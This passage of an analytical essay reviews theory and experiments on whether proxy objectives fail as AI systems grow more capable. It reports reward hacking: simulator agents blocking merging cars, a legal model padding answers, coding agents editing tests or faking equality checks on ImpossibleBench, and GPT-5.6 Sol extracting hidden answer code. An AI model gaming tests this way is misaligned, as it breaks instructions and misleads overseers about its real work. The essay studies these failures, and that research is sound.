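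## How fast does the error margin shrink as capability grows?

Marks drew the error margin as a line that falls as capability grows, but his axes have no units. Other researchers have since quantified parts of this relationship. Laidlaw and colleagues work out how much true reward a system can lose by optimizing a proxy whose correlation with that reward is known, and Karwowski and colleagues work out when an optimizer should stop. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable optimizer about what people want. Marks uses "capability" to mean the range of states a system can bring about. None of the others uses it in quite this sense, so their results need some translation into his terms.

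### A lower bound on the true objective

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true objective is r under the base policy. They define "reward hacking" as optimizing such a proxy and doing worse on the true objective than the base policy did. Their main theorem bounds how much worse the system can do.

The limit depends on how far the optimized policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's, measured by chi-squared divergence (χ²). This compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. It is the optimized policy's frequency divided by the base policy's, minus one, averaged over the optimized policy's visits. A policy that spends all its time in states that the base policy visits once in 500 steps has a divergence of 499.

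If we measure both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, the theorem is:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The proof starts by scaling both objectives to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, then subtracting r times the true objective from the proxy. The remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under that policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the mean of any quantity by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the base policy. The proxy gain therefore differs from r times the true gain by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²).

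This bound can be close to the actual result, as the earlier made-up example of two valued features shows. The features have a correlation of 0.90, but in 2 of every 1,000 states the first is 5 and the second is −5. Suppose the first feature is the proxy, the second is the true objective, and a system learns to visit only those rare states. The proxy then rises by 4.9 standard deviations and the true objective falls by 4.9, while the maximum fall under the bound is 5.1.

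For a given χ², a worse proxy lowers the upper limit on the guaranteed gain despite the factor 1/r, because a weak correlation limits how large the term in brackets can be. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gain is at most √χ² multiplied by (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. That multiplier is 0.27 when r is 0.5 and 0.63 when r is 0.9.

The correlation r alone doesn't determine whether a developer can safely benefit from a proxy. For every r between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which some policy improves on the base policy by both measures, yet the lower bound on the gain is never above zero. For every such r, there is also an environment in which the bound does rise above zero, and maximizing it leads to the best policy.

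The bound is also uninformative about states that the base policy never visits, because a single visit to one makes the divergence infinite. It covers harder selection among familiar kinds of behaviour, but not a system that has learned to do something entirely new, which is the case Marks worries about most.

### Keeping the top 1/n

One can turn the bound into a rate by applying it to a simple kind of selection. The following calculation is not in the paper. Suppose an optimizer keeps the top 1/n of the base policy's outcomes, ranked by a proxy whose scores follow a normal distribution. Each outcome it keeps becomes n times as frequent, so the divergence is n − 1. If g is the average proxy gain in standard deviations, the bound guarantees a true gain only when

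r > √(1 − g²/(n − 1))

The divergence grows in proportion to n, but g grows very slowly, so the required correlation rises quickly towards 1.

| n | Proxy gain (g) | Correlation needed for a guaranteed gain | Lower bound on true gain if r = 0.9 | True gain if r = 0.9 and both are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.96 | −1.9 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 0.994 | −11.6 | 3.0 |
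| 10,000 | 4.0 | 0.9992 | −44 | 3.6 |

The error margin, meaning the permitted shortfall from a perfect correlation, is 0.19 for n = 10, 0.04 for n = 100 and 0.0008 for n = 10,000. Each tenfold increase in selection divides it by five to seven, and for large n it is roughly (log n)/n.

For a learned proxy, we can state the same requirement as a limit on prediction error. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a reward model's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the variance of the true objective, its correlation is at least 1 − ε. An error of 19% of the variance is then small enough to keep the top tenth safely, while keeping the top ten-thousandth requires an error of about 0.08%, measured on the base policy's behaviour.

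The result is different in the last column of the table, where the proxy and the true objective are jointly normal. The expected true gain is then r times the proxy gain, so any positive correlation is enough to make it positive. Even a proxy with a correlation of 0.1 would produce an expected gain of 0.4 standard deviations at n = 10,000.

The two columns assume the same correlation and the same distribution of proxy scores, but differ in how the error depends on the true value. The bound has to allow for errors that fall almost entirely on the outcomes the optimizer keeps, which doesn't happen in the jointly normal case. For n = 100, a proxy could track the true objective exactly except that it overrates the top 1% of scorers by 2.7 of its own standard deviations and very slightly underrates everything else. Its correlation with the true objective would be 0.96, but the outcomes it selects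 would be no better than average.

One can build such a case for every n, so a developer who knows only the correlation cannot safely accept a lower value than the table requires, because some pattern of errors would make selection harmful. A developer who also knows where the errors fall can use a much weaker proxy. Gui and colleagues gained this kind of knowledge by using half of their prompts to choose a safe number of draws. How fast the margin shrinks therefore depends partly on what the developer has measured.

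### Tests of the bound

The theorem suggests training a system on the proxy minus a penalty that grows with √χ². In theory, the penalty's strength should be √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five environments.

In the traffic simulator, where the proxy is average speed, an unrestrained system learned to stop a car permanently on the slip road to a highway. No cars can merge, so the highway traffic speeds up while the cars trapped behind wait indefinitely. In a pandemic simulator, the system chooses how strict a lockdown to impose, and the proxy omits the political cost. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the system sets insulin doses. The true objective is the patient's health risk, but the proxy prioritizes the price of insulin.

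The fourth environment is a small chatbot. Its proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true objective. The last is a toy grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered.

All five proxies were positively correlated with the true objective under the base policy. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs at the best penalty strength tried. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

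| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every proxy led to worse results than the base policy when training had no penalty for departing from familiar behaviour, and to better results when it did. In the traffic and glucose simulators, the penalized systems achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true objective. In the pandemic simulator they achieved only 11%, so staying near familiar behaviour was safe there but gave up most of the possible improvement.

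These are favourable conditions, since choosing the best penalty strength requires seeing the true reward. In the traffic results, the best strength was 0.2 times the proxy's standard deviation. At 0.05 times, true reward fell to about −54,000, nearly as bad as with no penalty. The theoretical formula gives a strength of 0.2 for a correlation of 0.98 and 0.05 for a correlation of 0.9987, so a developer who overestimated the correlation by about 0.02 could lose nearly all the protection. Making the penalty too strong did much less harm, and a penalty five times as strong as the best one still beat the base policy.

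The kind of divergence matters too. The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of individual actions. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time is almost identical to the base policy by that measure, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty in a broad class based on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement, and in the pandemic and glucose simulators such penalties brought no real gain. Their own penalty compares how often the two policies visit each state. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, but they differ when a system acts over many steps.

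Chi-squared divergence also penalizes rare extremes far more than KL does. If a system makes some action 1,000 times as frequent as before, that action counts as 6.9 in the KL average and as 999 in the chi-squared average. The researchers used another language model to judge the trained chatbots against the base model. The five runs with a chi-squared penalty won 52% to 54% of the time, while the runs with a KL penalty won 12% to 54%. The 12% came from a run that had exploited the proxy.

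### Angles and diminishing returns

Karwowski and colleagues, who measure a proxy's error as an angle, also explain why a downturn can come late in training. They describe a policy by a list of numbers that records how often it takes each action in each state. The lists for all possible policies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Each objective corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy's reward under that objective depends only on how far it lies in that direction.

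An optimizer that starts inside the solid first moves straight along the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true objective is less than 90 degrees, this also raises the true objective. The optimizer reaches a face when some behaviour has become as frequent or as rare as it can be. It then slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and turns again at each new face until no move raises the proxy. Each turn could take it in a direction that lowers the true objective.

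A two-dimensional example shows when this happens. Suppose the true objective points 30 degrees to the left of the proxy. The optimizer first meets a wall facing 60 degrees to the left of the proxy, then another facing 20 degrees to the left.

| Part of the path | Proxy gain per unit moved | True gain per unit moved | Largest safe angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any wall | 1.00 | 0.87 | 90° |
| Along the first wall | 0.87 | 0.50 | 60° |
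| Along the second wall | 0.34 | −0.17 | 20° |

The true objective can fall only when its angle to the proxy is larger than the wall's. An error of 30 degrees is therefore harmless along the first wall but harmful along the second. Karwowski and colleagues prove that under steepest ascent, which always takes the direction that raises the proxy fastest, the proxy gain per unit moved never increases along the path. The walls' angle to the proxy therefore shrinks along the path, and so does the largest safe error.

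This leads to a stopping rule. If the true objective lies within an angle θ of the proxy, the optimizer should stop when the next step would raise the proxy, per unit moved, at less than sin θ times the fastest possible rate. In the example, sin 30° is 0.5, so the optimizer follows the first wall, where the rate is 0.87 of the fastest possible, and stops before the second, where it is 0.34. They prove that a step can lower some true objective within the angle θ exactly when its rate is below this threshold.

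Inverting the rule gives an error margin at every stage of optimization. When the proxy's gain per unit moved has dropped to half its initial rate, the largest safe angle is 30 degrees. At a tenth of the initial rate, it is about 6 degrees, and at a hundredth, about half a degree.

The rule closely resembles the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues, although the two papers derive them differently. A correlation r behaves like the cosine of an angle, so √(1 − r²) is the sine of that angle. The Laidlaw bound guarantees a true gain when the proxy gain divided by √χ² exceeds √(1 − r²), so it also compares the proxy's gain per unit of change with the sine of an angle. Expressed as an angle, the margin is 36 degrees for keeping the top tenth, 16 degrees for the top hundredth, and about 2 degrees for the top ten-thousandth.

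The two results still protect against different things. The bound compares the final policy with the base policy and gives most weight to changes that the base policy would rarely make. The stopping rule treats all changes in frequency alike and checks each step, so it also prevents a system from losing part of an earlier gain. The stopping rule is the stricter standard for a system that has already improved things a lot.

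Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in their artificial environments, where it prevented every downturn. It also lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. The loss was smallest in random networks of states, where half the runs lost almost nothing, and largest in grids where the agent had to avoid a cliff.

In the two-dimensional example, if the true objective points 30 degrees to the right of the proxy instead of the left, it keeps rising along both walls. The optimizer can't determine which side the true objective is on, so it stops before the second wall in either case and loses the gain available there. Smaller angles reduce this loss. The rule also requires someone to supply the angle. A guess that is too large only makes the optimizer stop early, but one that is too small can remove the protection entirely.

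In this geometry, greater capability can either widen the error margin or narrow it. A stronger system with more resources would have a larger solid to move in, so it could go further before it met a wall, and the margin would stay wide for longer, as in Neth's world with a larger budget. But new options also add dimensions to the solid. If the proxy and the true objective disagree about those options, the angle between them grows, even though nobody has changed either objective.

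In random environments, Karwowski and colleagues found no detectable effect of the number of states on the size of the downturn, and slightly smaller downturns when the agent had more actions. Larger angles produced deeper and earlier downturns, but the angle explained only about 8% of the variation in depth and 12% in timing. The results for states and actions are some evidence against the idea that a wider range of options automatically narrows the margin, but they are weak evidence about real proxies because the objectives were random. People design a proxy to fit the behaviour they have seen, so its errors are more likely to be in behaviour they haven't seen.

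### How much a designer has to specify

Marklund and colleagues measure error by how little the proxy conveys about the true objective. They quantify this with mutual information, the number of bits a person learns about the true objective by seeing the proxy. Whatever a designer uses to produce the proxy, whether code, written principles or a set of human choices, has to contain essentially at least that many bits.

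Their system is as capable as possible, in that it knows its environment and chooses whichever policy has the highest expected proxy score. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and it scores outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by two reference points. The first is the best result available from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or what people want. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result of competently pursuing an objective unrelated to what people want. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognize. They assume the second result is much worse than the first, and call a result catastrophic if it falls below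 a chosen threshold between the two. This assumption is close to the premise of the fragility argument, that a random arrangement of matter is worthless, so someone who rejects that premise won't find their theorem persuasive.

The theorem states that avoiding catastrophe requires at least

bits ≥ D / A

where A is the attainability of the most attainable single outcome. To find an outcome's attainability, take the best chance that a fully informed system would have of bringing it about, and average over the environments the system might be in. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins. The first lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold. The second does so with a probability equal to the average value achieved by optimizing the best unrelated objective, plus half the standard deviation of that value.

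If the threshold is 0.5 and the second coin lands heads once in 1,000 tosses, D is about 4 bits. That might be enough if the system could bring about any outcome. If each outcome is attainable in only one environment in a thousand, the requirement rises to about 4,000 bits, and at one in a million, it rises to about 4 million.

This is because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. Naming one safe outcome is little use if the system can't reach it, so the designer needs to name roughly 1/A of them.

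Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most cuts are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass, and the risk of a serious blackout grows. A designer could forbid any such trick once someone had thought of it, but there are too many to list.

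They estimate that describing a single outcome for this agent, a full record of future requests, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the designer would need millions or billions of such descriptions. This seems too high, because D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long they take to describe. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, about ten bits are enough to identify a safe one, however long its logs. For D to reach terabytes, only one outcome in 2 raised to the power of several trillion could be safe. The safe share could be that small if every possible string of logs counted as an outcome, since nearly all of them are meaningless noise. But no system could bring about most of that noise, so counting it would conflict with the theorem's assumption that an outcome's value is unrelated to whether it is attainable.

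With the more moderate figures above, the requirement is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million choices, which is a lot but not prohibitive.

### Independent rewards

The most important assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. A designer who learns that one outcome is good therefore learns nothing about any other, even one that differs only by a single line in a log file. An accurate proxy has to cover each outcome separately, so the information it requires grows with the number of outcomes.

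This assumption rules out the correlation that Marks's argument relies on. Suppose instead that the true objective is a weighted sum of ten measurable features. Ten bits are enough to fix each weight to about one part in a thousand, so 100 bits would rank every outcome, including ones that nobody had considered. The number of attainable outcomes would make no difference. (A defender of the theorem could answer that someone must first specify how to recognize features such as honesty in raw data, and this may take far more than 100 bits.)

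Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly address it by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have exactly the same reward, and rewards for different groups are independent. The theorem still holds, but A is now the attainability of the most attainable group. If groups are much easier to attain than single outcomes, the designer needs much less information.

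They doubt that this will help much, because they think similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, a system can bring about either all the outcomes in a group or none of them. If the environment is also deterministic, a group is exactly as hard to attain as a single outcome, and the requirement doesn't change.

That conclusion reverses if attainability varies independently among the outcomes in a group. Under that assumption, if 10 million outcomes have the electricity grid running normally all year, and each is attainable in one environment in a million, the chance that at least one is attainable is over 99.99%. The factor of a million disappears, and the requirement drops back to about 4 bits. The truth is probably between these cases, since minor details of a log file will often vary independently, while a fault that rules out one kind of normal year may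 rule out many others.

The repair also leaves out relations between groups. People who dislike blackouts in winter presumably dislike them in summer too, but if these preferences are in different groups, the designer in the model must supply each one separately. Marks's claim is about broad relations of this kind. The theorem is therefore better evidence about objectives that can't be generalized than about whether human values are such objectives.

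The theorem also gives no rate at which the margin shrinks with capability, because it assumes the system is already a perfect optimizer. If capability means the ability to bring about more outcomes, a more capable system has a higher A, and the requirement falls. If the system could reliably achieve any outcome, its designer would need to name only one good outcome. Designers of weak systems can't rely on this, but weak systems also search less thoroughly for the highest proxy score, and the theorem doesn't establish how these effects would balance.

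### Goldilocks' Law

Another theorem by Marklund and colleagues, Goldilocks' Law, does vary the strength of optimization. Here the system maximizes its proxy score minus a KL penalty for departing from the policies that look best without any information. They prove that for any limit on the number of bits, however small, the system can do better than the best uninformed policy with some proxy within that limit and some strength of optimization. The main condition is that some of those initial policies might in fact be better than others.

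A crude proxy can be enough. For example, suppose two policies look equally good, and a proxy identifies the better one 60% of the time. The proxy conveys only about 0.03 bits of information, but choosing by it is still better than tossing a coin.

This is consistent with Marks's view that imperfect proxies can be useful under limited optimization, but it is a much weaker claim than his. The theorem proves that a suitable proxy exists, but developers need to know whether the one they already have is suitable. The theorem also doesn't show how strongly to optimize or how that changes with the number of bits, and the improvement could be tiny.

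The form of the penalty also matters. KL divergence is infinite for any policy outside the initial set, so the system can never leave that set, however strongly it optimizes. If the set contains only a few policies, all harmless, optimization is safe at any strength. The result describes a real tradeoff between too little and too much optimization only if the initial set is broad enough to include dangerous policies. Marklund and colleagues do have such situations in mind, where every policy looks equally good to someone who knows nothing about the environment.

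## What happens when a stronger system optimizes the same proxy

The most direct test of Marks's claim is to keep a proxy fixed, train increasingly capable systems on it, and measure the true objective separately. If the error margin shrinks, a proxy that works well for weak systems should fail for stronger ones. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran this experiment in simulators of road traffic, a pandemic and a patient with type 1 diabetes, and in Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane along a river and shoots at enemies. (Laidlaw and colleagues also used traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators to test their penalty.)

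### Nine proxies in four simulators

Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies and trained neural networks of different sizes on each. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did larger networks do worse on the true objective? | Was the drop abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Gives too little weight to acceleration | No | – |
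| Traffic | Gives too little weight to lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Counts average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives too little weight to health | No | – |
| Pandemic | Omits political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | – |
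| Diabetes | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies failed. Only one of the four that counted the right features with the wrong weights failed, compared with four of the five that used different features or measured them in only part of the environment. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the results are consistent with Grace's view that wrong weights are less dangerous than missing features.

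In the traffic case with average speed as the proxy, small networks learned to merge a car from the slip road onto the highway, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge, as Laidlaw and colleagues also saw later. Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the slip road, and all 20 would travel at the same speed if the car merged. Stopping it raises the average if the other 19 then go more than about 5% faster. The person in the stopped car never arrives, but this counts in the proxy only as one speed of zero.

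Omitting political cost from the proxy led to a subtler failure in the pandemic simulator. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than smaller ones, before hospitals began to fill, which kept both infections and restrictions low on average. Pan and colleagues treat this as a failure because people may resent restrictions when they see no sign of an outbreak.

The diabetes result depends on whose objective counts as the true one. Pan and colleagues imagine a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, including the expected cost of hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. At the paper's assumed prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. Many people would prefer the safer treatment anyway, and Laidlaw and colleagues treated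 health risk as the true objective in their own diabetes experiment.

Greater capability helped in Riverraid when the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that kept the plane motionless and safe at the start.

### Other ways of raising capability

Larger networks aren't always more capable, so Pan and colleagues also varied training time, the precision of the system's actions, and the quality of its observations. In Riverraid, training for longer on a proxy that underweighted smooth movement helped at first and then did harm. Making the network larger hadn't caused this problem, so whether a proxy is safe can depend on which kind of capability increases.

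In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration left the proxy score about the same but lowered the score on the true objective. In the pandemic simulator, more testing for infections had a similar but smaller effect. A developer watching for suspiciously high proxy scores would not have detected the problem in either simulator.

These results support the view that the error margin shrinks with capability, at least for some proxies. Karwowski and colleagues found no such effect when they added states or actions to random environments. Pan and colleagues used more realistic proxies, each a simplification that a designer might plausibly choose, but they selected these proxies to study failures.

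They also measured the correlation between each proxy and the true objective, using one network from early in training and one from when the proxy score was highest. Most of the correlations were positive, including some for proxies that failed. The exception was average speed in the merging scenario, which had a negative correlation. (Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for average speed under human-like driving, so the choice of base policy matters.) The most highly correlated proxies didn't fail, and the negatively correlated one failed worst. This gives some support to Marks's view, but a developer would still need to know how high the correlation must be to avoid failure.

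### Can a margin shrink smoothly and still cause a sudden failure?

In four of the five failures, the proxy score jumped and the true objective fell sharply once the networks reached a certain size, because the larger networks had adopted a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions and report little warning before them.

A proxy can fail abruptly without the error margin collapsing. In the earlier example, lever A raises three valued features by 1, 0.8 and 0.7. Suppose lever B raises the first feature by b, which grows with the system's skill, but lowers the second by 1.5 and the third by 1. The true objective is the sum of the three features. The proxy gives the first feature a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of 0.1 each.

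| Effect of lever B on the first feature (b) | Weight needed to keep the system on lever A | Proxy score | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| 1.3 | 0.075 | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.125 | 1.25 | −1.0 |
| 2.0 | 0.25 | 1.75 | −0.5 |

The weight needed rises steadily, so the margin shrinks gradually. But the system keeps using lever A until b passes 1.4, then switches entirely to lever B. Until the switch, neither the proxy score nor the true objective shows that the margin is shrinking.

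A developer in this position could get a warning by training the same system on a deliberately worse proxy. In the example, a proxy that ignores the last two features fails once b passes 1, while the real proxy is still safe. This works only if the two proxies share a weakness, and the developer may not know in advance whether they do.

Pan and colleagues tried to detect failures after they had happened, using simple detectors that compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. The trusted policy came from a small or medium-sized network that performed acceptably. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random harmful policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Across five tasks, the three detectors they report scored between 45% and 89%, and each scored below 60% on at least one task. Unusual behaviour was an unreliable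 sign of harm, even with a trusted policy for comparison.

Language models face many tasks, and the threshold for exploiting the proxy probably varies by task. Their average rate of exploitation could therefore rise gradually even if behaviour on each task changes abruptly.

### A fixed proxy for legal answers

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. They kept this proxy the same and varied only the amount of training.

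The average proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 during training. On 320 separate questions, the share that the model answered correctly fell from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 7%. Its responses had grown until they reached the length limit, and most ended without the required "yes" or "no". The model may not have become any worse at law. Among the 35 or so questions it still answered, it got 66% right, compared with 56% before training, although 35 answers are too few to show an improvement.

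This collapse barely shows in the true reward that Sahoo and Shenk also tracked, which was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Their figures imply that this reward fell only from 0.10 to about 0.035, because a model that guesses and a model that never answers both average about zero. The proxy had almost no correlation with the true reward during training, so the experiment shows what happens with a bad proxy and is weaker evidence about the reasonably good ones that Marks has in mind.

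### Tests that no correct program can pass

Coding agents are language models that write and run software. Developers often train and evaluate them by checking whether their programs pass automated tests, which is a proxy for whether the software works. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives agents tests that contradict their instructions and measures how often they exploit this proxy.

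ImpossibleBench takes programming puzzles from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and bugs in real software projects from another benchmark, SWE-bench, and uses a language model to alter the tests in one of two ways. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires a wrong answer, such as 5 where the instructions imply 4. In the "conflicting" version, the program has to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. The instructions tell agents not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if they find a flawed one. An agent can pass only by violating its instructions, so the pass rate directly measures exploitation.

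Each version contained 103 puzzles and 349 software bugs, and agents could submit up to ten attempts at each task. GPT-5, which did best on the original tasks, exploited 76% of the one-off software tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Claude Opus 4.1 exploited 50% of the conflicting software tasks and OpenAI's o3 exploited 49%. The average across all eight models was 38%.

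Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally exploit the tests more, but in their results Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did so less often than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. The eight models came from several developers and differed in how they were trained, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of capability.

Some of the experiments changed what a model could do without retraining it. On the software tasks, better tools improved the models' performance on the original problems but also made them exploit the altered tests more. Letting them resubmit after a failure raised the average pass rate on the original problems from 80% to 83% and exploitation of the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%. These experiments come closer to testing Marks's claim because the model stays the same. But Zhong and colleagues suspect that the tools partly affect how inclined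 the models are to cheat, since developers mostly train models in similar settings.

### Ability and inclination

A model exploits a test only if it can find an exploit and then uses it:

exploitation rate = chance of finding an exploit × chance of using it once found

Suppose one model finds an exploit in 40% of tasks and uses it half the time, so it exploits 20% of tasks. If its successor finds one in 80% of tasks but uses it only a fifth of the time, the rate of exploitation falls to 16%, even though the successor finds exploits twice as often. Marks's error margin depends on which exploits a system can find, so a falling rate doesn't show that the margin has stopped shrinking.

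ImpossibleBench provides good evidence that inclination can change while ability stays the same. When the prompt told GPT-5 and o3 only to implement the function and leave the tests alone, they exploited more than 85% of the conflicting puzzles. The strictest prompt, which told them to stop if they found a flawed test, reduced this to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The wording did not significantly affect their performance on the original puzzles. On the conflicting software tasks, giving the models the option to stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

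A system's ability to exploit a proxy also depends on what the developer lets it access. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by editing the tests, which takes little skill once a model can change the file. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text the test compared it with. Hiding the tests brought exploitation close to zero but also reduced honest performance. Making the tests read-only prevented editing and preserved honest performance, but models could still use the other methods.

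Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose that exploitation escalates as models become more capable. They suggest that models first exaggerate superficial features such as length, then learn to fabricate reasoning, then manipulate whoever grades them, and eventually tamper with the tests or tools. The hypothesis is drawn from a survey of other work. One result from ImpossibleBench fits it poorly, since Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older and weaker model, was already editing tests.

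### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had difficulty measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model exploited METR's tests so often. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

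| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, but this doesn't mean the model cheated on most tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the longest of METR's tasks take a person about a day. A horizon of 270 hours is therefore extrapolated from much shorter tasks, and a few extra successes on the longest tasks can change it greatly.

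Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports that the earlier model, GPT-5.4, had a horizon of 5.7 hours under METR's standard rules and 13 hours if exploits count. The article is AI-generated and therefore a weak source, but if its figures are right, the horizon grew roughly twentyfold between the two models with exploits counted and roughly doubled without them.

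So the stronger model was probably both better at honest work and more prone to cheating. This differs from the failures in Pan and colleagues' simulators, where performance on the true objective fell. METR's standard score may even understate the model's honest ability, because it counts cheating as failure even on tasks the model could have solved legitimately. The immediate harm is that anyone who relied on the raw score would greatly overestimate what the model can do.

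### Later models that exploit less

Several Claude models released in 2026 exploited tests less than their predecessors. Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on capabilities and safety, with each major model. *Reward Hacking*, a set of online notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often that model and Claude Opus 4.6 exploited tests on impossible coding problems. All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* gives the rate for Opus 4.7.

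| Model | No special instruction | Instruction not to exploit the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.7 is better at software engineering than Opus 4.6 and exploited the problems just as often by default, so it was presumably no less able to exploit them. But it was far more likely to obey an instruction not to, which suggests that training had changed its inclination.

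The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which is consistent with 40 attempts for each. If that is the number, the fall from 45% to 37.5% is a difference of only three attempts and could easily be chance. The fall from 37.5% to 12.5% is a difference of ten attempts and is much less likely to be chance.

On impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated 24% of the time under a neutral prompt, compared with 13.3% for Mythos Preview. With an instruction not to cheat, the rates were 31.6% for Opus 4.6 and 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The instruction seems to have made Opus 4.6 cheat more.

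Broader measures of behaviour also show no steady deterioration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 and the company's best-behaved so far on its automated audit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a more capable model released in September, reports slightly worse results than Opus 5's but better than those of the earlier Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 was also less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. These audits cover many kinds of misbehaviour, and Anthropic conducts them on its own models, so they are only indirect evidence about how models exploit a fixed proxy. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent incidents involving AI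 models in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Moving proxies and hidden exploits

The comparisons between generations keep the test fixed but not the proxy that developers used in training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes a system that adapts to an unchanged evaluator from one whose evaluator people repair in response to what it does. Developers who find that a model edits tests can penalize this when they train the next model, which gives that model a better proxy. Lower rates in newer models then support Marks's hope that proxies will improve in time, but they don't show how those models would have behaved under the old proxy. Testing that would require training several models of different sizes on the same proxy, as Pan and colleagues did with their small networks.

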